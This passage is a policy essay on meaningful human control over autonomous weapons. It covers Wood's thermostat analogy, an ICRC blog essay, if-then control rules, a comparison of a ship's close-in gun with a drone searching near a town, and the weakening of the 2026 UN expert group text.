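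Wood illustrates this with an office thermostat that he can set only in the morning. It measures how warm he feels and adjusts the heating to suit him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which may make a visiting colleague with a medical condition ill. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to respond to reasons such as the colleague's health, and this thermostat doesn't. Wood answers that the thermostat was still under his control, and that he failed in his duty to his colleague, perhaps because he forgot about the visit.

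The example works well for responsibility. An officer who sends a drone to a road without checking when the school bus runs has made the same kind of mistake, and can't blame the drone. But Wood could have known who was coming to his office, whereas the officer can't know which vehicles will drive into the area during the next hour, however careful the preparation. If the drone hits a minibus that nobody could have expected, the officer is responsible for accepting a risk, but no person made a decision about that minibus.

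Wood also assumes that the people who build and use these weapons are trying to follow the law, reasoning that rules make no difference to people who ignore them. That is fair, but commanders who respect the law can still widen a search because a battle is going badly. A limit that one person can change under pressure provides less control than one built into the weapon.

A 2018 essay on the ICRC's blog, which does not represent the organisation's position, argues that "autonomous control is human control". It reasons that people write the software that determines when a weapon attacks, so the software is "itself the means of exercising human control". On this view, an army deciding whether to use an autonomous weapon is choosing between a decision that a person makes during the attack and a decision process that people specified earlier.

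Taken alone, this would put every weapon under human control, even one that attacked at random, and the word "control" would no longer rule anything out. The essay avoids that result by adding that control is meaningful only if people take whatever measures are necessary to make the operation follow the commander's intent and the law. Under this condition, they may rely on an autonomous weapon only as far as they can show that it works this way, so the argument depends on the tests used to show it.

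The essay also acknowledges that operators may still pick individual targets, or may make only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and leave the individual cases to the software. Choosing a category of targets is different from choosing a specific target, even if both are called "human control."

This account is harder to apply to learned software. One reader replied that programmers don't control what a machine later learns. A response below the essay accepts that developers would have to restrict and verify what the machine can learn, but leaves open whether they must foresee every change in its behaviour or only keep that behaviour within acceptable limits. A classifier that stops learning before anyone uses it raises the same difficulty because nobody wrote its rules.

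The essay sets aside objections based on human dignity and on the danger that wars become politically easier to wage. It suggests that if these objections are convincing, states should require human involvement for its own sake instead of presenting it as a form of control. This separation is useful because better limits and tests would not answer either objection.

### Matching the control to the situation

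Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the idea that planning alone provides enough human control. They associate this idea with the Netherlands, whose "wider loop" approach locates control in the decisions commanders make before an attack. They consider this approach largely unhelpful for targets that appear unexpectedly and deeply problematic among civilians. But they also think a single strict rule for every weapon would needlessly exclude some defensive systems.

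They propose "if-then" rules. The first part of each rule would describe the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, and the second would set the human control required. These rules would set out the exceptions to their default that people choose the targets:

- **Known targets:** if people have already found and mapped the targets, software may direct the attack as long as a human approves it.
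- **Unexpected targets in a structured setting:** the same applies if a human confirms that no civilians or civilian objects are there.
- **Defence of occupied sites and vehicles:** software may select and attack if a human supervises it and can override it.

Circling in search of targets, learned decision-making, and operating in a swarm would always raise the requirement, because they make a weapon less predictable. Wood's limits would then matter mainly as a way to qualify for an exception. Getting states to agree on what counts as a structured setting would be the main difficulty, since each would want a definition that covers its own weapons.

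### A ship's defences and a search near a town

Suppose a missile skims the sea towards a warship at 300 metres a second, and the ship's radar detects it 25 kilometres away. The crew has this long before it hits:

25,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 83 seconds

A gun for close defence, such as the American Phalanx, can reach the missile only near the end. If its effective range is 2 kilometres, it has:

2,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 6.7 seconds

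If six missiles arrived together, a person who had to approve each shot would have about one second per missile and would spend half of it reacting, so requiring approval for each target would make the gun nearly useless.

The limit on target type is the main safeguard for a ship's anti-missile gun, because hardly anything else flies towards a ship as low and as fast as a missile. A missile is also military by nature and has nobody aboard. The gun's short range limits where it can do harm. A time limit adds little, because an extra hour at sea doesn't bring many similar objects into view. Supervision matters mainly before the last few seconds of an attack, while the crew can still switch the gun off, for example because a friendly helicopter is returning. Testing is more informative than it would be on land, because stretches of open sea are fairly similar.

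These advantages depend on both the target and its surroundings, so they don't extend to everything called defence. A system that fires at aircraft over long distances has to tell a fighter from an airliner, and in 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for a fighter.

Almost all of this is different for the drone near the town. "Military vehicle" is a poor limit on target type if it includes lorries and pickups. Restricting the drone to tanks would help greatly, but would also prevent most of the attacks its users want. Moving the search away from the town would help even more than making the search shorter. Good results on a test range would be weak evidence of how the drone would perform on this road at this time of year.

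Human approval, however, is easy to provide as long as the link works. If the area also contains 10 military vehicles and the drone detects 95 per cent of them, it will make about 13 selections in the hour, or one every four and a half minutes, and 9.5 of them will be correct. A single operator could look at each vehicle and ask the troops nearby while the drone circles. So the best reason for leaving people out of the ship's defence, that they are too slow, doesn't apply here.

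The army could program the drone beforehand to return, or to attack nothing until contact resumes, if jamming cuts the link, and accept that some military vehicles will get away. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules would require this because the drone circles, uses a learned classifier and operates near civilians. Wood would presumably allow the search to continue if the officer had set responsible limits, but near this town it is hard to see what those would be, other than allowing attacks only on tanks.

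### What the UN experts kept and removed

The draft that governments brought to the expert group's last session contained most of these measures. According to the ICRC, paragraph 32 prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Paragraph 39 required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and the draft also called for tests in realistic and varied conditions. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists what paragraph 36 said about human judgement and control:

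- a responsible chain of command that can assess whether an attack is lawful
- limits on the scale of an operation, the type of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements
- assurances that only a human can change the target and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate the weapon

The text became weaker during the week. On 3 September the Chair said he had changed paragraph 39 because understanding of a weapon is "difficult to ensure". The new version required only that people be able to understand the weapon (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript). He also deleted a paragraph under which, in the December draft, states were not to make, buy or transfer weapons that can't comply with the law.

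The report that the group adopted on 4 September still affirms that human control and judgement are necessary for complying with the law, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). It also restricts weapons that can't comply, but it no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, or the design and development of weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair told governments the following week that the report specifies how people exercise control and requires that they can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

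Human Rights Watch had urged the group to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control", but the Chair and Turkey both spoke of "control and human judgement". If the report uses that order, a government could argue that software may supply the control, much as the 2018 essay does.

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia also forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) cites the same report as saying that each of the two countries had about ten lawyers at a closed meeting on the last day, and that smaller delegations struggled to follow the changes. Such a review would have been impractical for the ship's gun, but it was probably the most valuable safeguard in the draft for the drone near the town.

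Turkey's statement that the text does not require constant direct human control is reasonable, because nobody steers the fins of a laser-guided bomb. Its more important claim is that paragraph 36(d) allows autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has authorised (United Nations transcript).

If authorising the parameters is enough, an officer who approves an hour's search for military vehicles near a town has met the requirement, no matter how little those parameters exclude.

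Russia told the same follow-up meeting that states should decide for themselves which forms of control to use. Varella reports that in March the United States had proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". That phrase describes a person's attitude, and an officer could launch the drone near the town in good faith. The later Review Conference did not strengthen these terms, and Russia reportedly objected there even to the words "prohibitions and restrictions", according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

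National rules may also change. Tan writes that the 2023 American directive contains several provisions similar to those the diplomats removed from the UN text. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September.
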